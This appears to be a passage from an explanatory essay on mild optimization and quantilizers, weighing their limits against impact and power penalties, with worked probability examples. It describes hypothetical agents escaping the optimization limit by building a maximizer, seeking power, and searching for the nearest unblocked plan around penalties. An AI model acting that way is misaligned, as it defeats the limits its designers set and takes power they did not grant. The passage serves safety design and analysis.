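The bounds on quantilizers and on χ² divergence compare the planner with its reference distribution, so they give little protection if the reference is dangerous. If one reference plan in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q at 1% may cause one in every 10,000 choices. A robot that makes 10,000 choices a year could then cause a disaster every year. A reference policy that acts at random may be worse than one that imitates people, since a robot that moves at random knocks things over. But a learned imitation of people is also an estimate, and it may give too much probability to plans that no person would carry out.

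The reference distribution also has to include the plans the agent needs. A quantilizer can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the reference distribution, which limits rare successes as well as rare disasters. If only one reference plan in 10,000 works, a quantilizer with q at 1% chooses it at most 1% of the time. Mild optimization should therefore reduce performance only slightly on routine tasks but greatly on tasks that require unusual plans, where learned penalties are also least reliable.

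σ can be misleading when the reference contains very few cautious plans. Suppose the no-op has a reference probability of 1% and the weighted penalty of every other plan is 3 too low. Because nearly all the plans share this error, σ is only 0.3 and the scorer looks accurate, even though the robot should perhaps do nothing. The planner may still do no worse than its reference, but the reference almost always acts.

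An agent might also escape the limit by handing its task to another system. An agent that only seeks a good-enough result could build a maximizer, since that would achieve the result. MIRI's summary argues that a quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximizer is very unusual in the reference distribution. That condition seems to hold for a distribution based on office cleaners, but it might not for one based on programmers, who often write optimization software.

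### Penalize power or search less?

In a 2019 discussion of whether impact measures such as AUP could help with alignment, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued that mild optimization was the better fallback. An impact penalty still lets a planner optimize hard for a metric that isn't exactly right. When designers block one bad plan, the planner searches for the nearest unblocked plan. A slightly wrong penalty can also make the objective worse than it would be with no penalty, as in the earlier example of plans A and B.

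Demski conceded that a mild optimizer might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a system trying to have little impact would work to avoid such a catastrophe. But Demski considered negligence the easier problem to solve.

Critics of mild optimization reply that it only reduces the bias towards errors. A quantilizer is still more likely to choose plans whose penalties are understated, and designers have to decide how much of this bias to accept. They may also find it hard to stick to that decision, because each small increase in search strength improves performance and usually does no visible damage. Some critics would rather select plans by explicit safety criteria than rely on chance. Power-seeking also doesn't require extreme optimization. If a tenth of the reference plans gain power and these are the best at the task, a quantilizer with q at 10% will always gain power, even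 with perfect estimates of task reward.

Designers can combine the two methods by having a quantilizer rank plans by task reward minus an estimated power penalty. Suppose 0.1% of reference plans gain dangerous power, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of plans (q = 1%). If it ranks plans by task reward alone, it could choose a dangerous one up to 10% of the time. If a penalty pushes nine tenths of the dangerous plans out of the top 1%, that limit falls to 1%. If the penalty is worthless, or even favours the dangerous plans, the limit is still 10%.
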